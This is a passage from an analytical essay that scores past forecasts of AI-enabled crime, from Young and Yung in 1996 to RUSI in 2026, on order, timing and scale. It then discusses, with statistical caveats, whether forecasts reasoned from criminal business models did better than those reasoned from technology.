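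### The results together

The table scores each forecast on order, timing and scale. Since few forecasters put possible crimes in sequence, the "order" column records whether they picked the right developments.

| Forecast | Order | Timing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Yung, 1996 | Right | No date, and it took 17 years | None given |
| Schneier, 2014 | Right | "Soon", and it took under three years | None given |
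| Kaspersky, 2018 | Wrong after the first year or so | No date | Counted victims, missed income |
| Bisson, 2018 | Right | No date | None given |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Mostly right, but missed sexual images | Text and video on time, hacking late | None given |
| Caldwell and colleagues, 2020 | Three of the top six so far | Open until about 2035 | Rated harm and profit, without amounts |
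| Europol, UNICRI and Trend Micro, 2020 | Mostly right | No date | None given |
| NCSC, 2024 | Right that AI would improve existing methods | Help for novices came late | Attacks rose, cause unknown |
| NCSC, 2025 | Right so far about full automation | Deadline unclear | None given |
| RUSI, 2026 | Probably right about what limits gangs | AI agents spread sooner than expected | Too early to tell |
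| Cybersecurity Ventures, 2020 | Not applicable | 2025 | Probably at least ten times too high |

Forecasters were good at naming what criminals would eventually do, but they mostly didn't say when. Only Cybersecurity Ventures estimated how much money was involved.

People who reasoned from criminals' business models may have forecast better than those who reasoned from technology. Bisson and Schneier both considered who had a reason to do what, and both were right. Lyne and MacColl did too, and they seem to have been right about why more break-ins wouldn't bring in much more money. Young and Yung, and largely Brundage and colleagues, started from what the technology would make possible. They were right about the crimes but either couldn't say when they would happen or expected them too early. Kaspersky used neither approach, and its failure mainly shows the risk of extending a trend without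 asking what caused it.

The sample is far too small to support that conclusion. If forecasts based on business models were right only half the time, there would still be a 50% chance that at least two out of three were right. If one method were right 70% of the time and the other 50%, a standard statistical test would need about 90 forecasts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

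The sample is also biased toward forecasts that came true. People remember Young and Yung because ransomware became important, and have forgotten other researchers of the 1990s who described crimes that never happened. Sorting the forecasts into two kinds takes judgement. Europol and its partners, for example, began with criminals' existing methods and then asked what AI could add, so their forecasts could go in either group. It is also easy to see good business sense in a prediction after it has come true.

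A fairer test would collect every forecast of AI crime published in a single year, including the obscure ones. Someone who didn't know the outcomes would sort them by type of reasoning, and someone else would score them at a fixed date. Forecasters could make scoring much easier by giving a probability and a deadline.
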